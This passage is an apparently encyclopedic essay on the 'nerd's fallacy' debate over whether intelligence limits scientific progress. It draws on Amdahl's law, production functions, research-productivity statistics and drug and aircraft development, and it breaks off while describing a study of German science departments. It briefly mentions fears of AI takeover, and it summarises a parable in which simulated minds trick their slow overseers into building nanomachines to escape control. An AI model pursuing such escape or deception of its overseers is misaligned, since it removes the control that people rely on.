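# Is intelligence the bottleneck for scientific and technological progress? The "nerd's fallacy" objection and the evidence from drug development and engineering

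## What does the "nerd's fallacy" objection say, and what is it aimed at?

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who expect such a system also expect it to speed up science and technology enormously. The "nerd's fallacy" is an informal name for the mistake that critics see in this expectation, which is that people who are good at thinking overrate what thinking can do by itself. They argue that progress also takes experiments, clinical trials, factories, data and official permission, and that these stay slow and costly however clever the person or machine in charge. The dispute matters because promises that AI will soon cure most diseases and warnings that society will have no time to adapt both depend on the speed-up.

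### The forecasts

The best-known numerical forecast comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that, within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, it would produce the biological progress otherwise expected over the next 50 to 100. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, typically a new way of measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. With many more talented researchers, he thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often, or more. But experiments take time and some have to wait for others, so he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

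William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make a broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress, including scientific and other intellectual advances, into less than ten years. They illustrate the pace by imagining the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. In that version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the launch of the Manhattan Project.

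Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI systems' total thinking is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. Once the AI share starts to rival the human share, they argue, overall research effort should rise sharply, and technology should advance rapidly as a result.

In this argument, cognitive labour grows very fast. Cognitive labour means the reasoning, design, coding and analysis that go into research, whether people or machines do them. The critics mostly leave that growth unchallenged and dispute the next step, from more cognitive labour to more technology.

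Amodei gives an example of how such a step can fail. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Planes are then the bottleneck, or binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would speed up the whole process most, given how much there is of everything else. Because the bottleneck depends on the amounts of the other inputs, pilots become the bottleneck again if the air force buys enough planes.

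### The objection and where it comes from

The objection is that science has long been limited by a shortage of other inputs (the planes), not of researchers' intelligence (the pilots). People who raise it usually add that clever people expect cleverness to work on everything because it brought them their own success.

No one person seems to have coined the phrase "nerd's fallacy", but the idea goes back at least to 2008, when the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked what he called "thinkism" on his blog, The Technium. Kelly's *Thinkism* (2008) criticized a story popular among believers in the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI makes progress explosive. In the story, a new superhuman AI works out how to design proteins within hours and emails rush orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later, a courier delivers the parts of a nanomachine. Kelly predicted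 that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

Kelly argued that the story confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything published on cells, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Somebody has to run the experiments, and living things take days, months or years to yield a result. Kelly added in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. To the objection that a superintelligence would simulate the cell instead, Kelly replied that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and that checking that the omission did no harm still takes real time.

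Part of the story Kelly mocked has since come true, or nearly so. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein in seconds, where finding one used to take an entire PhD. But it learned from laboratory data that took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to produce, by Karthik Duraisamy's rough guess in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025). This gives both sides some support, since thinking did replace a slow experiment, but only after many people had done such experiments.

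The programmer Maciej Ceglowski came at the matter from another direction in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*. Much of what looks like the intelligence of individuals, Ceglowski argued, really belongs to the civilisation around them. Strand Intel's greatest chip designers on a desert island, and it would be centuries before they made microchips again. (The talk was about the fear that an AI might take over the world, not the hope of quick cures. So was Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), which charges the doomsayers with a "classic egghead blunder". For Elkus the great obstacle to a mastermind is other people, who misreport, disobey and cheat.)

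The main current version of the objection comes from medicine. Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and campaigns for faster clinical trials, opens *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) with a dinner at which an employee of an AI lab asks why Teslo still bothers with trial policy and says AI will soon be "hyperpersuasive". Teslo replies with cases in which the knowledge exists but the result doesn't follow. Builders have had the technology for better housing for decades, yet housing costs more than ever. Doctors saved an infant, baby KJ, with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child. The scientists have everything they need to do it again, but manufacturing costs, partly due to regulation, are an obstacle. The number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell for decades while the tools of biology kept improving.

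These are good cases, but they don't quite answer the man at the dinner. He claimed that enough intelligence would loosen the other constraints, including political ones, and all of Teslo's examples come from a world where nobody has had that much intelligence to apply.

The objection has persisted despite recent AI successes. Gautam Mukunda published a new version in September 2026, after OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in 88 hours. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) argues that knowledge gets harder to add to as it accumulates.

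### Three claims of different strength

People who raise the objection are not all claiming the same thing. Their claims come in roughly three strengths:

(a) Intelligence is not the only input to progress.

(b) Today, a little more of some other input, such as laboratory or trial capacity, would produce more progress than a little more thinking.

(c) Even unlimited intelligence would speed progress up only modestly.

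Both sides accept claim (a). Amodei writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists the speed of the physical world and the shortage of good data among its limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less explosive progress in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development. All three have already made the point that Kelly's collider example illustrates.

Teslo makes claim (b) about medicine. Becraft, the head of a biotech company, told a US congressional committee much the same in March 2026, saying that American laboratories produce increasingly sophisticated drug candidates but the infrastructure for getting them into patients has not kept up. Amodei partly agrees. In his essay, he expects other factors to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects intelligence to make it possible to get around them later, for instance through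 the invention of a cell-based test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

Only claim (c) would refute the forecasts. Duraisamy comes close to making it for commercial aviation, where even perfect AI might speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4, but thinks a tenfold speedup is plausible in pure mathematics. Amodei rejects as implausible the general view that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

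Claim (c) does not follow from (b). If the air force has 90 planes and 100 pilots, planes are the bottleneck, as in (b). But if the ten idle pilots know how to build planes, hiring more pilots is still a way to get more planes into the air, and (c) is false. Conversely, with 100 planes and 90 pilots, pilots are the bottleneck, but an unlimited supply of them would put only ten more planes in the air. So evidence about what holds research back today, which is most of the evidence anyone has, settles less about superintelligence than it seems to. Much depends on whether added intelligence could produce more of the other things research needs.

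What counts as "modestly" also depends on the comparison. Doubling the pace of biology would fall well short of Amodei's forecast, but it would be a very large gain by ordinary standards. Duraisamy, though sceptical, thinks that even a 15% gain in scientific productivity could have an enormous effect on GDP.

Opinion on (b) and (c) is still far from settled. In October 2026, the economist Noah Smith published *A golden age of science is coming*. A month later, in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) asked experts which biology tasks AI of roughly the present kind would speed up ten or a hundred times, and which only slightly. TsviBT listed the design of novel experiments and conceptual understanding among the tasks likely to speed up only slightly, and both are among the most cognitive parts of research.

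### What counts as intelligence

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. For example, a company might use machine learning to look for new materials. If "intelligence" means the algorithm that predicts from existing data which compound to try next, it is probably not the company's bottleneck, because a better algorithm can't do much when the data are patchy and experiments have to wait for the laboratory. If "intelligence" instead covers every decision anyone in the company makes, such as how to fix a faulty instrument, which data to buy or whether to merge with a rival, then calling it the bottleneck is uninformative, because better decisions would always help.

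People who expect a large speed-up tend to use the word "intelligence" broadly. Amodei complains that people keep picturing AI as a tool for analysing data, when his forecast is about a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would kill everyone, use the word even more broadly. *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines intelligence as what separates humans from mice, including charisma, rather than what separates nerds from jocks.

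A broad definition of intelligence answers the complaint that book-smarts don't run the world. But even on the broadest definition, some inputs to progress are not decisions, such as money, machinery, willing patients and elapsed time, including the time a cell culture takes to grow. Cognitive labour, as defined above, excludes these inputs, so evidence can help show whether it or they limit progress.

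There is also a difference between smarter thinking and more of it. In another 2026 essay, on the blog Noahpinion, Smith discusses a suggestion by the AI researcher François Chollet that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, because past a certain point there is little left to gain. Smith accepts that this may be true, and that machines may never surpass people by as much as people surpass dogs. But the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, while anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more copies of an AI.

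More thinking and better thinking would affect the bottlenecks differently. A million competent chemists could propose far more compounds than the world's laboratories could test, whereas one chemist with superhuman judgement might propose the right compound on the third try, making further tests unnecessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies mainly on more thinking, while Amodei wants both.

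Smith suspects that many intelligent people tacitly take the quality that made them stand out to be "the fundamental stuff of the Universe". Venkatesh Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), writes of "anthropic narcissism". This diagnosis may well be right about people's psychology, but a motive for overrating intelligence does not show that anyone has overrated it. The same suspicion applies to someone who has spent years on trial policy, who has a motive to believe that trials are what matters. Teslo sees this and wonders whether the whole position might be "cope".

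### From idea to drug, and from drawing to aircraft

A new drug begins with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target and improve it until they have a candidate, which they test in cells and animals. In the United States, the company then needs the go-ahead from both the Food and Drug Administration and an ethics board before testing the drug in people. Phase I trials check safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III trials, by far the largest, must confirm that it does. The regulator then reviews the results. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, according to Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), and the trials take roughly seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug.

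An aircraft also starts with mostly cognitive work, as engineers design it with software that already does much of the calculating. In Duraisamy's outline, the company then has to build prototypes, put them through thousands of hours of physical tests and convince the regulators. Mass production then requires a new supply chain and new manufacturing lines, and airlines must still retrain their pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A typical pill is fairly easy to make in bulk once the trials are over, but a manufacturer with a certified aircraft design and a few flying prototypes still has to work out how to build hundreds more at a price that airlines will pay.

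## How much faster can research go if only the thinking speeds up?

Suppose a drug project spends four years on work that a computer could in principle do, such as choosing a target, designing molecules and analysing results, and eight years on experiments and trials. (These round numbers are illustrative, not industry averages.) If AI made the thinking instantaneous and changed nothing else, the project would take eight years instead of 12, which is 1.5 times as fast.

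### Amdahl's law

The rule behind this sum is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. Let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and let thinking become k times faster. Thinking then takes p/k of the original time, while everything else takes 1 − p, as before. The speed-up of the whole project, S, is the old time divided by the new:

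S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k approaches 0 and S approaches 1/(1 − p). For the drug project, p is one third, so the limit is 1.5, and thinking ten times faster already gives 1.43. In a field where thinking takes up 90% of the time, the limit is 10, and thinking ten times faster gives 5.3, while a hundred times faster gives 9.2.

The result depends heavily on p, and the values people use for it are mostly guesses. Duraisamy uses this formula to get a tenfold speed-up for mathematics and a 1.4-fold speed-up for aviation, with p set at 90% and 30%, both rough suggestions. Teslo's figure of about seven years for clinical trials is an observed duration, but we can't work out p from it either, because some of that time goes on planning and paperwork that AI might shorten.

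*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same law to Amodei's forecast. If 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up, and the other 10% is a chain of insights that each depend on the one before, then science can go at most about ten times faster. That would turn 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which matches the forecast. But the 90% is an assumption, and 95% would have doubled the maximum speedup, so the match only weakly supports the forecast.

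In Liang's model, insight is the slow part, and the routine work that speeds up includes running assays and screening compounds. Critics of the "nerd's fallacy" have almost the opposite bottleneck in mind. The model leaves out physical delays, which Liang grants may matter more in drug discovery than anything it includes. The tenfold limit also wouldn't hold for every superintelligence. Liang argues that extra copies of an AI can't shorten a chain of insights, but a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through a year's worth of the chain in a few days.

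### When thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law treats the work that remains as a fixed list. In practice a chemist who thinks harder can often get away with fewer tests, at least up to a point. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one looks like this:

Y = (a × T^r + (1 − a) × E^r)^(1/r)

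Here Y is research output, T is thinking and E is experiments, each set to 1 at today's level, and a is the weight of thinking. The number r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If the elasticity is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots. Below one, research needs both inputs, and adding more thinking alone eventually stops helping. Above one, research could in principle proceed without experiments.

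The table gives research output, as a multiple of today's, when thinking and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments stays the same. (At an elasticity of exactly one, the formula turns into the square root of T times E.)

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
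| 2 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, with a in place of p. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law to predict the pace of science is therefore assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The table also shows that when elasticity is below one, the limit on what unlimited intelligence could achieve can still be large. At 0.8, the limit is 16 times today's output, which is more than Amodei forecasts for biology, but getting near it would take far more than a hundredfold increase in thinking.

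Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this kind of function to the many tasks involved in producing new ideas. They take an elasticity below one as the natural case. If it were above one, human researchers would not be essential, and accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode, even without further automation. With an elasticity below one, automating a batch of research tasks typically gives a one-off gain, after which the tasks left to people limit progress again. But if automation continues, it can permanently raise the growth rate, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

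Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until its productivity at cognitive tasks is unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may still be modest. Output explodes if the AI can also keep finding better ways to do the physical tasks, but they doubt that it always could, since growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve". Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only a little, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Aghion and colleagues add that good ideas may get scarcer, in which case an AI that is better at finding ideas would still be searching the same limited supply.

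Later work calls the essential, slow tasks "weak links". Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of all inputs to the economy, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula above gives the same 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 but would give 100% at 0.5, so the result is very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody knows well.

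Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.5 for this number, partly because studies of how easily machines replace workers typically arrive at about that figure. They also point out that computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. In their main simulation, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without any acceleration.

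This is reasonable evidence about the economy but weaker evidence about laboratories. How easily machines replace factory workers is a poor guide to how easily thinking replaces experiments, and the estimates for research itself come mainly from AI development. The simulation is also very preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of the speed of past automation. The lesson from computers is limited too, because the weak link alongside them was often human thought. An AI that could decide which matrix to invert would remove that link, and the next one might or might not be as weak.

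Some economists and forecasters therefore expect automation to overcome these limits. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that when tasks complement each other, automating the last ones is the most valuable because it removes the final bottlenecks. If full automation is possible, they find it hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

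In research, full automation would mean robots that build laboratories and run the experiments. That could add many experiments, so E would no longer be fixed at today's level. But robots couldn't shorten the waiting that some experiments require, such as the two years a mouse takes to grow old.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei suggests talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning the extra progress that a little more intelligence would bring if everything else stayed the same. To estimate those returns, we need to know what else is in short supply, and Amodei lists five factors.

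Kelly's essays already covered two of them, the speed of the outside world and the need for data, though Amodei adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger collider built sooner. Some systems are intrinsically complex or chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict how three bodies move under each other's gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and fears, which in Amodei's view have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

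Some of these limits are firmer than others. The speed of light is fixed, but governments can change their rules on clinical trials, and researchers can collect missing data. Amodei expects intelligence to get around more of the obstacles over time, which in the economists' terms means the elasticity is low in the short run and higher in the long run. He may be right, but we can't tell from a list of obstacles how long the short run will last. If the instruments needed to get around a limit take 20 years to build, the forecast of 5 to 10 years will be wrong even if the theory behind it is right.

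Amodei bases his expectation of a tenfold speed-up in biology on the history of discoveries. The same few people often make several of the big ones, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searching. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is a fair example of thinking as the bottleneck, although part of the delay went on experiments to find out what CRISPR does for the bacteria.

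Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast a pace. These views are compatible because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times, but they can pursue many lines of research at once. One year may be too short for the several rounds of experiments that ten years allows.

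### Fewer tests and better bets

The strongest reply to Amdahl's law is that p is not fixed, because thinking can change how much testing a project needs. The eight years of testing in the example are the product of two numbers:

project time = thinking time + (successive rounds of testing) × (time per round)

Say a project takes 12 years, with four two-year rounds of testing and four years of thinking. A researcher who thinks infinitely fast but no better than before still needs all four rounds, so the project takes eight years and goes 1.5 times as fast. If better thinking also cuts the number of rounds to two, the project takes four years and goes three times as fast. With a single round, it takes two years and goes six times as fast. Better thinking might also shorten each round by finding a different kind of test, as engineers do when they replace some physical tests with simulation.

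Researchers can also run the rounds at the same time, but this takes many more experiments when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project needs three experiments in a row, and each can come out in ten ways. To run them all at once, a laboratory must prepare for every possible result, which takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three. Good judgement reduces that number. If the researchers can tell beforehand that only two of the ten results are likely each time, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments will usually be enough. Running experiments at the same time doesn't work if a later one needs something physical from an earlier one, such as a grown tissue or a patient who has already had the first dose.

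More projects might succeed even if none gets any shorter. Latency is the time one project takes from start to finish, and throughput is the number of projects that succeed per year. So far, Amdahl's law has been applied here only to latency. Suppose companies start trials of 100 drugs every year and 10% win approval. If better thinking helped companies pick better candidates and raised the success rate to 50%, the same number of trials would yield 50 new drugs a year instead of 10, a fivefold rise in throughput, even though each drug would take as long as before.

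A patient who is ill today might not see much difference, because the first of the additional drugs would arrive only after the full length of the trials. After that, the gain would be enormous. It would have a limit, since a success rate can't exceed 100% and the most that better selection could do here is multiply approvals by ten. (More candidates could raise the number further, but only with more trials.)

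How far this helps science as a whole depends on how much of progress has to happen in order. Researchers can work on 50 diseases with unrelated cures at the same time, so throughput is what matters there. But if a cure for ageing needs five discoveries, each taking four years of experiments and building on the one before, it will take 20 years however many other projects succeed. Amodei thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. The forecast relies heavily on this judgement, which he bases on experience rather than a count.

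### Why the record so far can't settle it

The historical record doesn't show how much research gains from better thinking, because the intelligence of the best human researchers has hardly varied while their instruments, budgets and libraries have improved greatly. It shows what happens when people of roughly constant ability get better tools, but it contains no case of minds far beyond the human range working with the tools of their day.

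In the formula from earlier, if thinking and experiments are weighted equally, a 10% increase in thinking raises research output by 4.8% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 4.9% when it is 2. That difference is too small for historians to detect. But if thinking increases a hundredfold, output doubles when the elasticity is 0.5 and grows thirtyfold when it is 2.

This is a problem for sceptics who infer from the past that intelligence matters little, but it is no better for optimists, who have the same record to work with. (The number of researchers has changed a great deal, so history does have something to say about more thinking. It says much less about better thinking.)

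### How much could a perfect reasoner infer?

Running fewer tests and making better bets both require someone to predict what a test would have found. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral, presents the most extreme view of how far prediction could go. The average person in the story has an IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker between bright and dim once a second, and over a month and a half they send about four million bits. These form a picture from another universe, which scientists have ten years to study before the next one arrives. From a handful of such pictures, they work out most of the other universe's physics. Its inhabitants, who think slowly and are not very intelligent, are running humanity as a simulation. Humanity eventually tricks one of them into mixing some vials that arrived in the mail, which produce nanomachines. All of this takes three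 days by the aliens' clocks.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the available evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not favour that hypothesis. He agrees that there is a limit to what data can reveal, but says people wrongly assume that humans come close to it. In theory, one yes-or-no observation can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty could single out one possibility in a million.

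*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, argues that three frames might well suggest that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they can accelerate, but would not show why the apple falls. A huge unseen mass might be attracting it, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Two apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. To measure such an attraction in the laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Astronomers needed precise observations of Mercury and of starlight passing the Sun to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's.

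The physicist's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity. More frames would not have helped much, because the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple adds almost no information to the first twenty.

The reply is convincing about knowledge but less convincing about hypotheses, which were the subject of Yudkowsky's sentence. One commenter argued that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory when written in its most natural form, so a superintelligence would have no reason to rank it far below Newton's. The spaceship example helps this side a little, because Einstein started from the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But a list of hypotheses that includes the right one is not yet a discovery, and a drug company already has plenty of hypotheses about which molecules might work.

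Choosing between hypotheses requires data that bear on the question. By the rules of probability, the odds between two hypotheses change only if one predicted the observations better than the other. Suppose one hypothesis is that a new drug damages the liver of one patient in a thousand, another is that it never does, and both predict exactly the same results for every experiment so far. Those results can't change the odds, even if an infinitely fast computer analyzes them. Yudkowsky concedes in the story's commentary that a bit of data carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

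We don't know how often existing data lack the answer. The liver damage may have left a faint trace in the results for a similar drug, which no human has thought to compare. A superintelligence would find many such traces, and each would save a test. Still, some of the world's best minds in the story spent ten years on the second picture, and the scientists had to make major changes to their theory when the third arrived.

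When existing data can't settle a question, a better reasoner can still choose better experiments. If there are 1,000 equally likely explanations and exactly one is right, someone who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. Someone who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining explanations will need about ten, or 98% fewer. If each test takes a month, this cuts the time from about 40 years to less than one. But no amount of intelligence will bring the number of tests much below ten as long as each one gives only a yes or a no. To do better, somebody has to build an instrument that measures more at once.

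## Has more or better brainpower sped up research in the past?

Research has grown enormously over the past century, so we can check whether more thinking has brought faster progress. The best-known study of this, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017), examined computer chips, farming, medicine and the whole American economy. It found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere.

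Bloom and colleagues usually define research productivity as the rate at which a technology improves, in per cent a year, divided by the amount of research devoted to it. They measure the amount of research by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of college-educated men. If that average is $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on R&D counts as having 100 "effective researchers", even if half of the money goes on machines.

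Computer chips are their clearest case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. That pace held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

| Field | Period | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
|---|---|---|---|
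| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, including pest and weed control | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | it rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
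| Cancer, counting all publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For the economy as a whole, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. That growth rate fell by less than half, so most of the 41-fold fall comes from the rise in research. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

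The figures depend heavily on what counts as research. The 18-fold rise for chips becomes 8-fold or 26-fold depending on how much of each company's R&D is included, and 347-fold for Intel alone (though Intel was tiny in 1971). Research productivity also doesn't always fall steadily. In medicine, the years of life saved for each published cancer trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling steeply.

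Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post from an economics think tank, objects to measuring research productivity by percentage growth. It questions why we should expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling something forever. Chips became roughly three million times as dense between 1971 and 2014, so the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. If we count transistors added instead of percentage growth, researchers became vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

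Percentage growth is still the useful measure here, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade means a century at roughly the usual pace. For chips, that pace has been a doubling every two years.

### Weak returns or harder problems?

A sceptic and an optimist about AI can both use these numbers. The sceptic notes that chips improved no faster with 18 times as much research, and concludes that more thinking achieves little. The optimist replies that the problems got harder, that progress would have slowed badly without the extra researchers, and that AI could supply the thinking the world is short of. Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* leans towards the optimist's reading. It argues that ideas naturally get harder to find and that a growing population is one of the most likely ways to avoid stagnation.

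The two readings fit the same formula, which Bloom and colleagues take from earlier growth theory:

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. In chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density rose by 35% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, β is more than 3. Chips therefore had unusually mild diminishing returns. Their research productivity fell so far because companies did so much research and advanced the technology so far.

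With this formula we can estimate what would have happened if research on chips had stayed at its 1971 level. By 2014, chips would have been about 1,000 times as dense as in 1971, instead of three million times. The industry actually reached the 1,000-fold mark around 1991, so by this estimate the additional research put it 23 years ahead. That gain seems substantial, although it took an 18-fold increase in research.

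The same approach gives a rough estimate of the research needed for a century of economic progress in ten years. If research effort must double every 13 years to maintain growth, it will have to be about 200 times today's level after a century. The total over the century would be about 3,900 years of research at today's rate. In the formula, progress depends only on total effort, so achieving it in ten years would take nearly 400 times today's rate of research.

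That would be hopeless with human researchers, but it may be feasible with machines that anyone can copy. The figure is probably too low, because so many researchers working at once would often duplicate each other's work. In one of their checks, Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising research effort to the power of 0.75, so that a 400-fold increase counts as a 90-fold one.

A more serious problem is that S combines thinking with everything else that research budgets buy. A chip company pays for clean rooms and test wafers as well as engineers, and a 400-fold increase in S means 400 times as much of everything. If AI multiplied only the thinking, the effect would depend on how easily thinking can replace the other inputs, which is the elasticity from the previous section. So the 18-fold rise isn't evidence that thinking alone has weak returns, and the calculation for the economy doesn't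 show that thinking alone would be enough.

### Are ideas the problem at all?

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the finding behind both readings in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues often infer the number of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on competition, regulation and other factors. They count patents instead, using census records on American companies from 1977 to 2021.

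Patents per dollar of R&D rose over the period. When a company raised its R&D spending by 10%, it tended to get about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by the 2010s. These are correlations, and even at the later rate, doubling the budget would go with only about 40% more patents. When a company's patents grew, its sales per worker also tended to grow, and this link did not weaken. Other factors pulled growth down after the early 2000s.

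Among companies listed on the stock market, however, patents per dollar did fall. Bloom and colleagues used such companies for part of their evidence, and Fort and colleagues argue that this leaves out a growing share of American invention. When Fort and colleagues counted only "breakthrough" patents, or weighted patents by how often later ones cited them, productivity rose both overall and among listed companies.

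Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion about American manufacturing, estimating that the return on an additional dollar of R&D has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies kept raising their research budgets if research productivity was really falling by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for companies suggest. Bloom and colleagues' answer for chips is that demand grew so fast that even unproductive research was worth paying for. Ando and colleagues instead argue that new products now make rivals' products obsolete sooner. If so, one company's gain is partly another's loss, and research can pay well without doing much for the economy.

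These studies weaken the case that research has become less productive across the whole economy. They cast less doubt on the results for chips and corn, because Bloom and colleagues measured those technologies directly. A patent is a legal claim, and more patents don't change how much research it took to double the number of transistors on a chip. Fort and colleagues also accept that patents cover only some ideas.

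According to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, a huge supply of additional researchers is exactly what the economy needs if each researcher achieves less and less. (Goldschlag works for the group, a think tank.) But if Fort and colleagues are right that researchers are as productive as ever, the obstacle to growth lies elsewhere, perhaps in how slowly ideas spread between companies or in an ageing workforce. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. AI researchers would then be less likely to make everybody rich quickly, but they could still invent things, since the finding implies that research turns money into inventions about as well as it ever did.

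### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

To find out whether people or equipment matter more, we can compare German university departments that lost mainly scientists with those that lost mainly buildings. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933 onwards, and Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings a few years later.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger used both events to study physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria. He listed their scientists at seven dates between 1926 and 1980, recorded their publications in top journals, and added archival data on the dismissals and bomb damage.

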